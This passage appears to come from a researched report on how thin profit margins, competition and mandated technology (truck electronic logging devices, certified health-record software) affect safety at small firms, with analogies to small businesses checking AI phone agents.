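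Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies whose debt was higher by 22% of their assets had injury rates about 5.6% higher the following year. Filer and Golbe found instead that companies with more debt were safer if their margins were low. The results may differ because Filer and Golbe counted violations of safety rules, not injuries. An inspector can see that a machine has no guard but not that a training session never took place. A company under pressure from lenders might therefore fix what outsiders can see and spend less on the rest, which would lower its violations and raise its injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest a similar explanation, and Golbe and Filer acknowledge that better compliance may not mean a safer workplace.

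*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that break the terms of a loan, which gives lenders more say over the companies' operations. It concludes that pressure from lenders to cut costs can worsen working conditions, which supports the view that debt makes workplaces more dangerous.

### Accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to their target. Each 10% deviation above or below the target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The data covered 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a plane hit by a baggage cart, and the pattern was the same for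 5,829 less serious incidents.

The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) traces the idea to the behavioral theory of the firm, which holds that companies judge their results against goals. According to Madsen, people take risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. An airline just short of its profit target has a reason to seek a little more profit, while one far above or below the target gains nothing by doing so.

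Rose's estimates imply that airlines doing much worse than usual are more dangerous, while Madsen's imply that they are safer. This may be partly because Rose's model assumes that accidents move in one direction as margins rise, so it cannot detect a peak in the middle. If most airlines in Rose's data were above their targets, such a peak would look like a steady decline in accidents as profits rose. That would weaken the case that thin margins are dangerous, because the pattern would come from comfortable airlines getting safer rather than struggling ones getting more dangerous. However, the link between margins and accidents in Rose's data was strongest at small airlines that were losing money on average. This doesn't settle the matter, because an airline can lose money and still beat a low target.

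Madsen's pattern gives another reason to expect trouble in thin-margin industries. Many small firms aim to break even, and a carrier that keeps $20 from a $2,000 load is always close to that target. Such a firm might skip a check it could afford because one more load would cover the month's payroll.

Large, profitable companies can face the same pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs.

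### When business is too good to stop

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studies American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices they cannot influence. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but the mine also loses more revenue for every hour it spends on training or repairs instead of producing metal.

The cost of lost production mattered more. When the price of a metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker at mines producing it rose by about 0.15% in the next quarter, and inspectors found about 0.13% more violations. Mines also hired more people when prices rose, and new workers get hurt more often, but injuries increased among experienced workers too.

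The researchers then separated the effect of having more money from the effect of being busier. Many companies own mines that produce different metals. If the price of copper rises, a company's gold mine may receive some of the copper mine's extra cash, but its own output is worth no more. Injuries at the gold mine fell in these cases, which agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's results. This explains how injuries can rise in booms even though firms are safer when they have more money.

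Thin profits and a lot of work are a bad combination for the firms most likely to use AI agents, because the owner can't afford to pay someone to check an agent's calls and doesn't have time to check them personally. Some freight brokers were in that position in the first half of 2026.

### Airline deregulation

The evidence so far concerns what firms do when they have less money. The best-known test of whether competition makes them less safe is the deregulation of American airlines. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board limited competition on fares and controlled which airlines could enter the market. The number of airlines flying large aircraft then rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, and several large airlines got into serious financial trouble. If competition makes airlines less safe, accidents should have increased.

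Moses and Savage found that the accident rate of large jet airlines was 36% lower in 1979–87, after US airline deregulation, than in 1970–78. In a review of the research, *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) puts the drop at 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after it. Accidents had already been falling for years, so Rose also checked whether the improvement slowed. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the earlier trend, although those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer period and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978, so the conclusion may depend on which years and accidents researchers include.

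The overall decline in the accident rate doesn't contradict the link between profit and accidents. In Rose's main estimate, a five-point drop in every airline's margin would raise the accident rate by about 5%, which would not be visible while better aircraft and air traffic control were cutting the rate in half. Rose warned in 1990 that the findings on profit were not evidence for or against deregulation, because nobody had established how much deregulation had changed profits or whether airlines had been spending the right amount on safety before it.

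Some of the spending that airlines cut may have been waste. Rose's review describes a study of 42 jet engines. Airlines took these engines in for maintenance less often after deregulation, but the chance of an engine shutting down did not increase. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents overall. A small firm under pressure may similarly drop checks that were not catching any problems.

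Safety rules also stayed in place, and in 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines on pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Passenger deaths per boarding on these airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a larger airline, had a safety record as good as that of the jets. Rose doubts that their routes and aircraft fully explain this record. If Allegheny's supervision was responsible, supervision by a franchisor or software vendor might also make small firms' use of agents safer.

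Moses and Savage report that the FAA went from 4 inspectors per airline in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and that it skipped most routine inspections while it was certifying new airlines. They found no sign that weaker enforcement affected the accident rate, but they think the government should not have taken the risk.

### Competition from imports

Factories that compete with imports are a closer comparison with small firms, because some of them are small. McManus and Schaur (2014), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, studied American factories between 1996 and 2007, when imports from China grew quickly in some industries and slowly in others. In the average industry, Chinese imports more than doubled over five years. An increase of that size raised the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of factories by about 13 percentage points, so a rate that would otherwise have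 fallen by 10% rose by 3%. The effect was about 10 points at the median factory and unclear at the largest.

McManus and Schaur explain this with a version of the limited-liability argument. An injury costs a factory money in later years, through insurance premiums and lost skills, but only if the factory is still open. A factory that expects to close therefore has less reason to avoid injuries and more reason to push its workers harder. Temple University (2025) summarizes a related explanation by Mao and colleagues, in which imports reduce sales and profits, and factories then cut spending on safety equipment and training.

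Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found that industries with more import competition had lower injury rates and a larger share of safe jobs. Both results can hold even if competition makes individual factories more dangerous, as long as enough dangerous work moves abroad or disappears. Customers of a small firm under competitive pressure would then still face the added risk, even if the industry becomes safer after the firm closes.

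Together with the airline evidence, this suggests that competition harms safety mainly at small firms that may not survive, and that strict rules can offset the harm.

### What may carry over to checks on software

Checking an AI agent resembles the safety spending that these firms cut. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, and that its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A contractor's accounts don't list an hour spent listening to an agent's calls as safety spending either. If the contractor stops listening, the saving is immediate and nothing else changes for weeks.

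The link between thin margins and accidents could be stronger for agents than for factories, because a company pays part of the cost when its own workers get hurt, while an agent's mistakes often hurt callers who never complain. Research on customer harm that Cohn and Wardlaw cite is consistent with this, finding that airlines in financial distress lose more bags and arrive late more often, and that companies with more debt are more likely to recall products. Rose attributes the stronger effect at small airlines to their greater freedom from regulators, an explanation that also applies to a plumber whose call logs no inspector will read.

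The link between low margins and accidents could also be weaker for AI agents. Reviewing an agent's calls takes the owner's time more than cash, so a contractor with little work and little money might check more carefully than a busy, profitable one. Poor firms may also buy fewer agents, or use them for less, and so have less to check. Surveys found that firms using AI tended to perform better than others, which is consistent with this.

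Nobody appears to have measured whether firms with thinner margins check their AI agents less. The mining study suggests a way to do it. Suppose a roofing company has branches in two cities, each with its own phone agent, and a hailstorm hits one city. The storm brings money to the whole company but extra work to only one branch. If the vendor's logs show that staff in the other city start reviewing more of their agent's calls, a lack of money had been holding them back. If staff in the city with the storm review fewer, the cause is lack of time, and a subsidy for testing would do little to fix it.

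## Electronic logging devices in small trucking firms

In December 2017, a federal rule began requiring most long-distance truckers in the US to install an electronic logging device (ELD), which few small carriers had the means to assess. An ELD connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck is moving, so inspectors can see whether the driver has worked too long. The rule's effect on small firms is easier to study than the effect of AI agents because government records cover inspections and crashes before and after the change. The regulator also let sellers certify their own devices, and the results of that decision can now be seen.

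### What the device records

Federal rules have limited the hours of interstate truckers since the 1930s. Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have since evaded the limits whenever obeying them cost money. A driver hauling goods may drive for up to 11 hours within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off. The 14-hour clock keeps running while the driver waits at a warehouse.

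On a paper log, a driver who had waited five hours at a loading dock could write down a shorter wait and still drive for 11 hours. J. J. Keller's *ELDs and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post from a company that sells logging devices, describes this as a common use of the "flexibility" of paper. An electronic logging device (ELD) makes this harder because it automatically records when driving starts and stops. Drivers and carriers can make limited edits, but the original record is supposed to be kept.

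The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, required electronic logging devices for most drivers who had to keep logs (FMCSA, 2015). The rule exempted drivers who needed a log on no more than eight days in any 30-day period, and trucks older than model year 2000. Inspectors enforced it lightly from December 18, 2017, and strictly from April 1, 2018.

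FMCSA forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued these benefits at $572 million a year, less than a third of the expected yearly cost of $1,836 million. The rule passed its cost-benefit test because FMCSA also expected $2,438 million in paperwork savings. The costs included $790 million for complying with the hours rules, so the agency knew that carriers would lose working time if logs were accurate. The crash forecast depended on how drivers would respond to the lost time.

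### Accidents after the mandate

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses large carriers as a comparison group because many of the largest had installed the devices years before the mandate. The mandate changed little for them, so their record in 2018 shows roughly what would have happened to small carriers without it. According to a summary by the University of Arkansas's Walton College, the study compared smaller carriers with eight large ones, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 1, 2018.

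The table compares carriers of different sizes before and after the mandate. The figures come from *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article the researchers wrote for the trade magazine MH&L News. An owner-operator is a driver who runs a one-truck business.

| Carrier | Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Weekly accidents, 2017 to 2018 | Weekly unsafe-driving violations, 2017 to 2018 |
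|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Down from 10.6% to 6.0% | Up 11.6% | Up 43.4% |
| 2 to 6 trucks | Down | Up by a similar amount | Up 18.6% |
| Large carriers | Already rare | Slightly down, not significant | Up 6.5% |

Carriers with two to 20 trucks had 9% more accidents after the electronic logging device mandate, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. With the devices, drivers broke the hours rules far less often, but the carriers whose compliance improved the most had no fewer crashes.

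The 11.6% figure is an unadjusted year-to-year comparison, and it overstates what the study can prove. More small carriers on the road, or more freight, would also produce more accidents. The researchers adjusted for this using an index of freight spending, government registration data and the number of inspections. They were then confident that small carriers' safety had not improved relative to large carriers', but found only "some evidence" that it had worsened.

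None of those adjustments measures how hard small carriers were working. Freight rates were high in 2018, and small carriers depend more than large ones on the spot market, where rates rise first. High rates could have hurried small truckers even without the new devices, much as high metal prices seem to have hurried miners in the study by Charles and colleagues. Large carriers are therefore an imperfect comparison.

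### Why drivers may have hurried

Truckload carriers mostly pay drivers for the amount of work done, usually by the mile, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile, averages 55 miles an hour and normally spends three hours of a 14-hour working day on loading, fuel and breaks. That leaves 11 hours for driving, or 605 miles. If a slow warehouse adds two hours, the driver covers only 495 miles and earns $66 less. To cover 605 miles in the remaining nine hours, the driver would have to average 67 miles an hour.

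Drivers could recover the $66 more easily with a paper log. Once the electronic device prevented that, they could still make up the money by speeding, tailgating and changing lanes frequently, because the device enforced only the hours rules, which don't cover how people drive. Criminologists call it offense displacement when people who can no longer break one rule start breaking another. According to Walton College, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations after the mandate.

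Whether fewer hours violations and more unsafe driving make roads more dangerous overall depends on how many crashes each kind of violation causes. Walton College reports that research ties fatal truck crashes much more closely to unsafe driving than to fatigue. If, for illustration, long hours caused 10 of every 100 crashes and unsafe driving caused 30, and crashes changed in proportion to violations, the mandate would prevent about four crashes and add about eight.

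A large carrier loses less from the same two-hour delay. Many large carriers leave trailers at their customers' warehouses, so a driver can drop an empty one, hook up a full one and go. Small carriers can't afford spare trailers, so their drivers have to wait while somebody loads the truck. Scott and his coauthors therefore proposed more flexible hours rules instead of abolishing the devices.

### The dispute over speeding

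Steve Bryan, chief executive of the trucking-data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that the industry had a "dramatic" drop in speeding violations in the eight months after April 1, 2018, compared with the eight months before.

An industry-wide total could hide a rise among small carriers, but that can't fully explain why the two sets of figures differ, since the University of Arkansas reports that unsafe-driving violations rose at carriers of every size. The difference in study periods matters more. Bryan compared August through March with April through November, so his first period had mostly colder months and his second mostly warmer ones. More than three months of his "before" period also fell after the mandate had started. Scott and colleagues compared the same weeks of 2017 and 2018. Their count also included offenses besides speeding, so speeding could have fallen while tailgating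 rose.

Bryan did not dispute the findings on crashes, which are harder to attribute to changes in enforcement. The number of recorded speeding violations depends partly on how many trucks the police stop, and inspectors may have stopped more small carriers in 2018 to check for the new device. Crashes are recorded whether or not an inspector is nearby.

His explanation for the drop is still plausible. Carriers often bought ELDs as part of a larger system that also reports each truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when a manager can see their speed. If that is right, the same product could make a 200-truck fleet safer but do nothing for an owner-operator, who has no manager.

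The study's data end five months into strict enforcement, when drivers and warehouses were still adjusting, and the study calls for replication. The National Academies report confirms part of the result, finding that hours violations at carriers with 100 or more trucks fell substantially between 2009 and 2022, partly because of the mandate. The report did not estimate the mandate's effect on crashes, and its sample leaves out nearly all small firms. Within that sample, carriers twice as large had about 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government cannot confirm whether the mandate has improved safety. More than eight years after the mandate took effect, the forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes a year remains unsupported.

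### A list that sellers could join by themselves

The rule required carriers to choose a device from FMCSA's public list of registered ELDs. Makers joined the list by self-certifying that their devices met the technical standard, though a small carrier could reasonably take a listing for government approval. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, notes that makers did not have to submit devices for independent testing. Canada set up a third-party certification process instead, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

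Self-certification avoided outside testing, which takes time and costs money that makers would pass on to carriers. It also suited a mandate that covered most of an industry and so needed many suppliers by the deadline, and it did produce them. Mahoney (2025), in *FMCSA removes five ELDs, warns fleets to switch by Dec. 16*, counted 1,133 registered devices in October 2025.

Many electronic logging devices were the same product under different names. Developers sell their software to other companies, which each brand and register it separately, a practice called white labeling. Wilkens, cybersecurity director at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), describes families of more than 100 devices that share parts of their software. A carrier that compared ten brands might have been looking at the same program each time.

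The seller of an ELD may know as little about it as the buyer. In Overdrive's *Revoked ELD maker reveals 'huge' demand for HOS-cheat devices*, the owner of a small company that sold dispatch and safety services to truckers said it had bought its ELD software from another vendor and registered the device "to make money". The company certified the device to the federal government without examining it, and learned only later that somebody could rewrite the logs remotely. Its contract forbade it to name the original developer.

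### Devices that helped drivers cheat

In November 2026, FMCSA described providers whose customers could allegedly call a support line to erase driving time while the truck was still on the road (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). Other providers allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 miles an hour. At that speed, a 650-mile trip that takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour appears to take only five.

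Drivers at Extra Mile International, a carrier with about 200 trucks, swore in court documents that their ELD came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* reports that another provider's device allowed a driver to operate for 47 hours before a deadly crash. Neither report can show how common such services are.

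Inspectors have trouble catching tampered devices. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes Jeremy Disbrow, a specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors, as saying that they "usually look perfect". Some providers also alter shipping papers to match the false logs. An inspector can spot a crossed-out line on a paper log more easily than a clean electronic record that was falsified after the fact.

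Carriers created much of the demand. After Overdrive's coverage suggested that the small dispatch company still had other devices for sale, the company received many calls and emails from people asking about illegal services. Akerlof's model doesn't cover this market, because some buyers wanted the defective product and would have paid more for it.

The law required small carriers to buy an electronic logging device, but competition may have influenced which device they bought. Mahoney (2026) cites experts who describe a two-tier market, in which carriers that ignore the hours rules run nearly twice as many miles a week as those that follow them. If a truck costs $1,500 a week in loan payments and insurance, that is 60 cents a mile for a carrier that drives 2,500 miles and 30 cents for one that drives 5,000. The cheating carrier can therefore charge $210 less for a 700-mile trip and earn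 the same profit on it. An honest truckload carrier earns less than $20 on a $2,000 load, so it cannot match that price without losing money.

### Revocations and stricter vetting

FMCSA revoked 21 devices in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025). It revoked 38 in 2025, an increase of more than 80%, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) gives a higher count for 2025, with 62 new entries on the revoked list a month before the year ended.

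In December 2025 the agency announced a new vetting process. Staff now check an applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with devices that are already registered, revoked or under review. They can approve the application, ask for more information, investigate further or deny it. The comparison closes a loophole that let vendors register revoked devices again. But staff still review what the vendor submits, and nobody has to test the device in a truck.

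Removals rose sharply in 2026. FreightWaves counted 27 by early March. By August, Overdrive reported 95 since January 2025, which implies about 57 in 2026. On November 12, FMCSA removed 133 more, of which it revoked 121 and providers had withdrawn 12. The year's total is therefore at least 190, equal to about one in six of the devices registered in October 2025.

The increase in revocations mostly reflects closer scrutiny by the regulator. The process for listing these devices dates from 2017, and the listed suppliers did not suddenly get worse in 2026. Not every revoked device is a cheating device. FMCSA generally gives no specific reasons, but a safety consultant told Bulk Transporter that audits had found devices failing to report basic data such as engine hours or odometer readings. Some makers fix the problem quickly. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that FMCSA reinstated a device called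 DSG Elogs in January 2026, though by May one called DSGElogs, apparently the same product, was on the revoked list again.

White labeling slows revocation. Joe Ohr, the NMFTA's chief operating officer, told Overdrive that the makers of five devices revoked in the summer of 2026 accounted for 171 devices on shared software. If all 171 had the same weakness, revoking five removed about 3% of the devices with it. Makers of several devices accounted for 56% of revocations in 2026 up to mid-November, according to CCJ.

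Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* reports that the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, and the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance want third-party certification. Certification would catch devices that don't record engine hours, but it would do less about a support line that erases hours on request, because a vendor could start editing logs after its device had passed every laboratory test. A maker can also cheat on the test, as one maker of medical-records software did. The trucking group's plan, published in November 2026, therefore starts with monitoring the data that devices produce and leaves third-party certification for the longer term.

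### What a revocation costs a small carrier

A carrier has 60 days to replace a revoked device. Until then, its drivers go back to paper logs or separate logging software. After the deadline, inspectors can cite drivers who still use the old device and order them off the road. Carriers that used the devices removed in November 2026 have until mid-January 2027.

Replacing a device may cost a carrier less than the contract for the old one. The safety consultant said that some carriers were locked into three-year contracts with providers that didn't deliver what they had promised. Suppose a carrier with five trucks pays $30 a month for each and has two years left. If the vendor holds it to the contract, the carrier owes $3,600 for a service it cannot legally use. A truckload carrier would need the profit from more than 180 loads to cover that. The carrier also has to retrain its drivers, which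 will have been unnecessary if the old device returns to the list three weeks later.

Wilkens recommends asking each vendor who wrote its software and whether other brands use it. Both a fleet with a compliance department and a two-truck carrier can ask, but the dispatch company in Overdrive's report had promised its supplier not to answer such questions.

The list gives a carrier some legal protection. Amundsen Davis' *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process* advises carriers to document that they relied on it in good faith, since a crash victim's lawyer could use a revoked device against them. According to the article, stricter vetting should strengthen that defense. The advice is sensible, but a carrier that is protected by checking the list has less reason to check the device itself.

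Small carriers may eventually stop using electronic logging devices. Mahoney reported in March 2026 that federal regulators were weighing a proposal to let drivers return to paper logs, which could end the mandate for small carriers. Owners of trucks from before 2000 are already exempt, and FMCSA has affirmed that exemption, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026). Walton College suggests studying whether some firms keep old trucks running to avoid the devices, even though those trucks are less reliable and use more fuel.

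### From logging devices to AI agents

The crash study suggests that an agent's harms may appear in the work around it rather than in its own output. Suppose a heating contractor's phone agent answers every evening call and fills the calendar with eight visits a day instead of six. If the technician still works ten hours, the time for each visit, including the drive, falls from 100 minutes to 75. The technician might then start skipping the test for gas leaks, even if the agent booked every visit correctly. Checking the bookings would not reveal this, just as an accurate ELD log did not show tailgating. Owners with thinner profit margins would find it harder to turn down the two extra visits.

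The problems with the ELD register also have a close parallel in AI agents. Many "AI receptionists" run on the same few models, so a fault in one product may be present in many others, and vendors may not be able to explain how their products work. If a government set up a register of AI agents and let vendors certify themselves, owners would probably trust it more than it deserved. Regulators took eight years to start seriously reviewing applications to the ELD register.

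Electronic logging devices differ from AI agents in why firms adopt them. The mandate forced the devices on truckers who had never wanted them, and some of those truckers looked for devices that didn't work. A plumber who chooses to rent a phone agent wants it to book the right day, and so does an honest vendor. The exception is an agent whose main product is a record for somebody else. A freight broker that wants proof of careful vetting might prefer an agent that approves nearly every carrier and writes a tidy explanation each time.

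The mandate is also weak evidence about whether competition rushes firms into adopting a technology. It applied to rivals at the same time, so no small carrier installed an ELD out of fear that another would adopt one first. The pressure on those carriers came afterward, from customers who paid the same rate for a trip even if the driver lost two hours at a warehouse.

An ELD only records. If it breaks, the log is wrong, but the driver still decides how fast to go and when to sleep. An AI agent that books a carrier or cancels a nurse's visit can cause harm with no human decision in between, so its errors add to the effects of any change in how people around it work. Agents are also harder to check. FMCSA had a written technical standard for ELDs, and an auditor could establish that a device wasn't reporting engine hours by looking for them. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for phone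 agents, and certifying an agent at one plumbing firm might be little evidence that it would work at another.

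## Record systems in medical practices and software outages at car dealers

Makers of electronic logging devices could certify their own products, but when the US government paid doctors to replace paper charts with software, it required an independent test. Many of the buyers were again small firms that could not judge what they were buying. An electronic health record (EHR) system stores a patient's chart, sends prescriptions, orders tests and warns of dangerous drug combinations, and a practice that adopts one comes to depend on its vendor. In 2024, doctors and car dealers were affected when suppliers shared by thousands of firms stopped working.

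### Subsidies with a deadline

A 2009 law offered each doctor up to $44,000 through Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, or nearly $64,000 through Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. To qualify, doctors had to use a certified electronic record system and declare that they made "meaningful use" of it. Medicare would gradually cut its payments to those who didn't. Schulte and Fry (2019), in *Electronic Health Records Creating a ‘New Era’ of Health Care Fraud*, put the total paid to doctors and hospitals at $38.4 billion by September 2018.

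The subsidy could exceed the price of the software. eClinicalWorks, a leading vendor to doctors' offices, sold a package for $11,925 at Sam's Club, a warehouse chain, according to KFF Health News' *Death By 1,000 Clicks*. A doctor who received the full $44,000 would have had about $32,000 left to cover training and lost working time. So even a practice that doubted the product had a reason to install it.

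The pressure on practices came from the government, but vendors were competing for customers. Glen Tullman, who led the vendor Allscripts until 2012, told KFF Health News that companies saw a one-time chance to gain market share and planned to "go back and fix it" later. John Halamka, who chaired the committee that wrote the certification standards, thought 18 months was too short to turn a regulation into a usable product.

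Small buyers had more trouble than large ones meeting the program's terms. Schulte and Fry report that auditors checked almost 50,000 doctors and other professionals who had declared meaningful use, and nearly 28% failed, compared with 5% of hospitals. Some of the professionals may have failed only because they lacked the paperwork, which a hospital has staff to keep.

### Sixteen drug codes

To get certified, a vendor had to declare that its software met the government's criteria and pass a test run by an accredited independent body. Vendors knew the test questions in advance, including the 16 or so drugs that the software would have to prescribe.

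In May 2017, eClinicalWorks and several of its staff agreed to pay $155 million to settle a government lawsuit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, the software was supposed to look up the standard code for any drug in a complete database, but the company allegedly typed the 16 codes on the certification test directly into the program instead. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions, and that it kept an inaccurate log of what users did. eClinicalWorks denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations.

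A tester who picked 30 drugs at random would probably have exposed the trick at once. Doctors using the software had little chance of noticing it, because they choose drugs by name and have no reason to look up the codes. Other alleged faults were just as hard to see. KFF Health News reports that drug interaction warnings stopped if a doctor customized the order. The doctor would then see no warning, just as with a safe prescription.

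The software also offered several ways to order a test, and some of them allegedly didn't work. In one Vermont case, the government alleged that a doctor's order for a head scan never left the system. The patient died of a brain aneurysm about two months later.

Some customers noticed faults and complained on a user forum. But the fullest account came from Brendan Delaney, a technician New York City had hired to work on the system at its Rikers Island jail. Delaney counted 1,884 lab tests that had never produced a result. Few practices with two or three doctors employ anyone to check their software this way.

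Vendors also made it harder for doctors to learn from each other. Their contracts often discouraged customers from discussing safety problems in public. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) found that four of the six vendors that had settled with the Justice Department had allegedly paid kickbacks to promote or sell their products, so a doctor who asked a colleague for advice might have received a paid recommendation. In the cascade model, a few honest public reports can correct an industry's mistake, but these practices made honest reports rarer and harder to distinguish from paid ones.

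Four of the six vendors, though not the same four, had allegedly misrepresented their software to get it certified. At least 76,831 clinicians used the six vendors' products during the years in question, including 35,451 who used eClinicalWorks. These figures cover only the vendors the government pursued, out of more than 700.

### Why the customers stayed

eClinicalWorks' software stayed on the market, and most of its customers kept it. Steve Waldren of the American Academy of Family Physicians told Schulte and Fry that a practice couldn't just "pick up another EHR, put it in and move your data over". The government estimated that a provider whose vendor shut down would face costs of at least $33,000. It withdrew certification from about 100 products, but most of them had few users or none.

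The settlement gave customers rights that a small practice could hardly have negotiated alone. For five years, eClinicalWorks had to let an outside organization assess its quality controls, tell customers promptly about safety problems and provide updated versions for free. It also had to transfer customers' data to a rival without charge if they asked.

Certification became looser in at least one respect. In September 2017, four months after the settlement, the government stopped testing whether software could check for an insurer's list of covered drugs and began accepting the developer's own declaration that it could (revision history of *§170.315(a)(10) Drug-formulary and preferred drug list checks*).

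A later law required vendors to test their certified products in real use and publish the results. Handley, Farlese and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate*, read eight large developers' reports on one requirement, the exchange of patient summaries between providers. Readers could not judge from any of the reports whether the exchange worked. eClinicalWorks, for example, gave the number of messages sent and received but not the number attempted, so 10,000 messages sent could mean no failures or a 50% failure rate. The bodies that review these reports also depend on the developers as customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

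### What the systems did for patients

The Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organization, runs a test that is much closer to actual use. Hospital staff enter fictional patients into their own live system and order drugs that would harm those patients, and the score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the average score across 2,314 hospitals rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when the systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders.

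Much of the shortfall seems to come from how hospitals set up the software. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used drug-warning product scored 94% on the test in its factory settings. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of record system a hospital used explained almost none of the variation.

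Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells the product, which benefits if buyers blame the installation. The factory settings also display every possible warning, and hospitals have good reason to switch some off, because staff who see too many learn to ignore them. Even so, a certificate based on the factory version would have been little use for judging any particular hospital.

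Studies that measure actual harm are more encouraging. The review *Economic evaluation and analyses of hospital-based electronic medical records (EMRs)* includes a 2019 study by Hydari and colleagues in which record systems reduced patient safety events, such as medication errors and falls, by 17.5%. In *The Impact of Meaningful Use and Electronic Health Records*, Trout, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that hospitals with full systems did better on a few safety indicators but no better on a combined score.

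All of these studies cover hospitals. For small practices, some of the best evidence comes from New York City, which subsidized eClinicalWorks for independent practices and sent staff to help them use it. *Sustained Improvement in Clinical Preventive Service Delivery Among Independent Primary Care Practices* (Wang, Sebek and colleagues, 2013) followed 151 of them, nearly all small, from October 2009 to October 2011. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had it under control rose from 55.3% to 64.1%, and the share of smokers who got help quitting rose from 29.3% to 46.2%. Practices with one provider generally did about as well as larger ones.

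The study had no comparison group, and some of the gains may reflect better record-keeping. The figures also came from software whose reliability the government later disputed. But both accounts of eClinicalWorks could be true, since a system can remind doctors to discuss smoking with thousands of patients and still lose an occasional order for a scan. Help from specialists probably mattered too, since Wang and colleagues say a practice may need two to ten specialist visits a year. Few small firms that rent an AI agent get such help.

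### When the claims stopped moving

Doctors' offices rely on other suppliers besides the vendor of their record system. Many bill insurers through a clearinghouse, a company that checks claims and passes them on. On February 21, 2024, a cyberattack disabled one of the largest clearinghouses, Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

The American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024) reports an informal survey of more than 1,400 respondents, taken five to six weeks after the attack. Over 77% had experienced disruptions. Among those who answered the financial questions, 80% had lost revenue from unpaid claims, 55% had used personal funds to cover expenses and 31% had been unable to make payroll. Only 15% had reduced office hours, so in effect many owners were lending their practices money to keep seeing patients.

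In a follow-up survey by the American Medical Association in late April, 85% of respondents still had disrupted payments, although UnitedHealth had announced that service was back. About a quarter reported that their revenue in the previous week was more than 70% below normal.

Practices in trouble were probably more likely to respond, so these percentages overstate how common the problems were among all practices. The association said that practices with ten or fewer physicians seemed especially hard hit, but the published results don't compare practices by size, and these small practices made up nearly four-fifths of the first survey's respondents. Much of the missing revenue was late rather than lost, though a delay can be enough to make a firm with little cash fail. Revenue was lost when an insurer refused a claim for missing its deadline, which 27% of respondents to the follow-up survey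 reported.

### Two weeks without CDK

CDK Global sells the software that car dealers use to complete sales, look up customers, schedule appointments and manage repairs. Fortune (2024) reported that it served almost 15,000 dealerships when attackers forced it to shut down most of its systems on June 19, 2024. CDK said on July 2 that "substantially all" dealers were back, according to TTNews' *CDK*.

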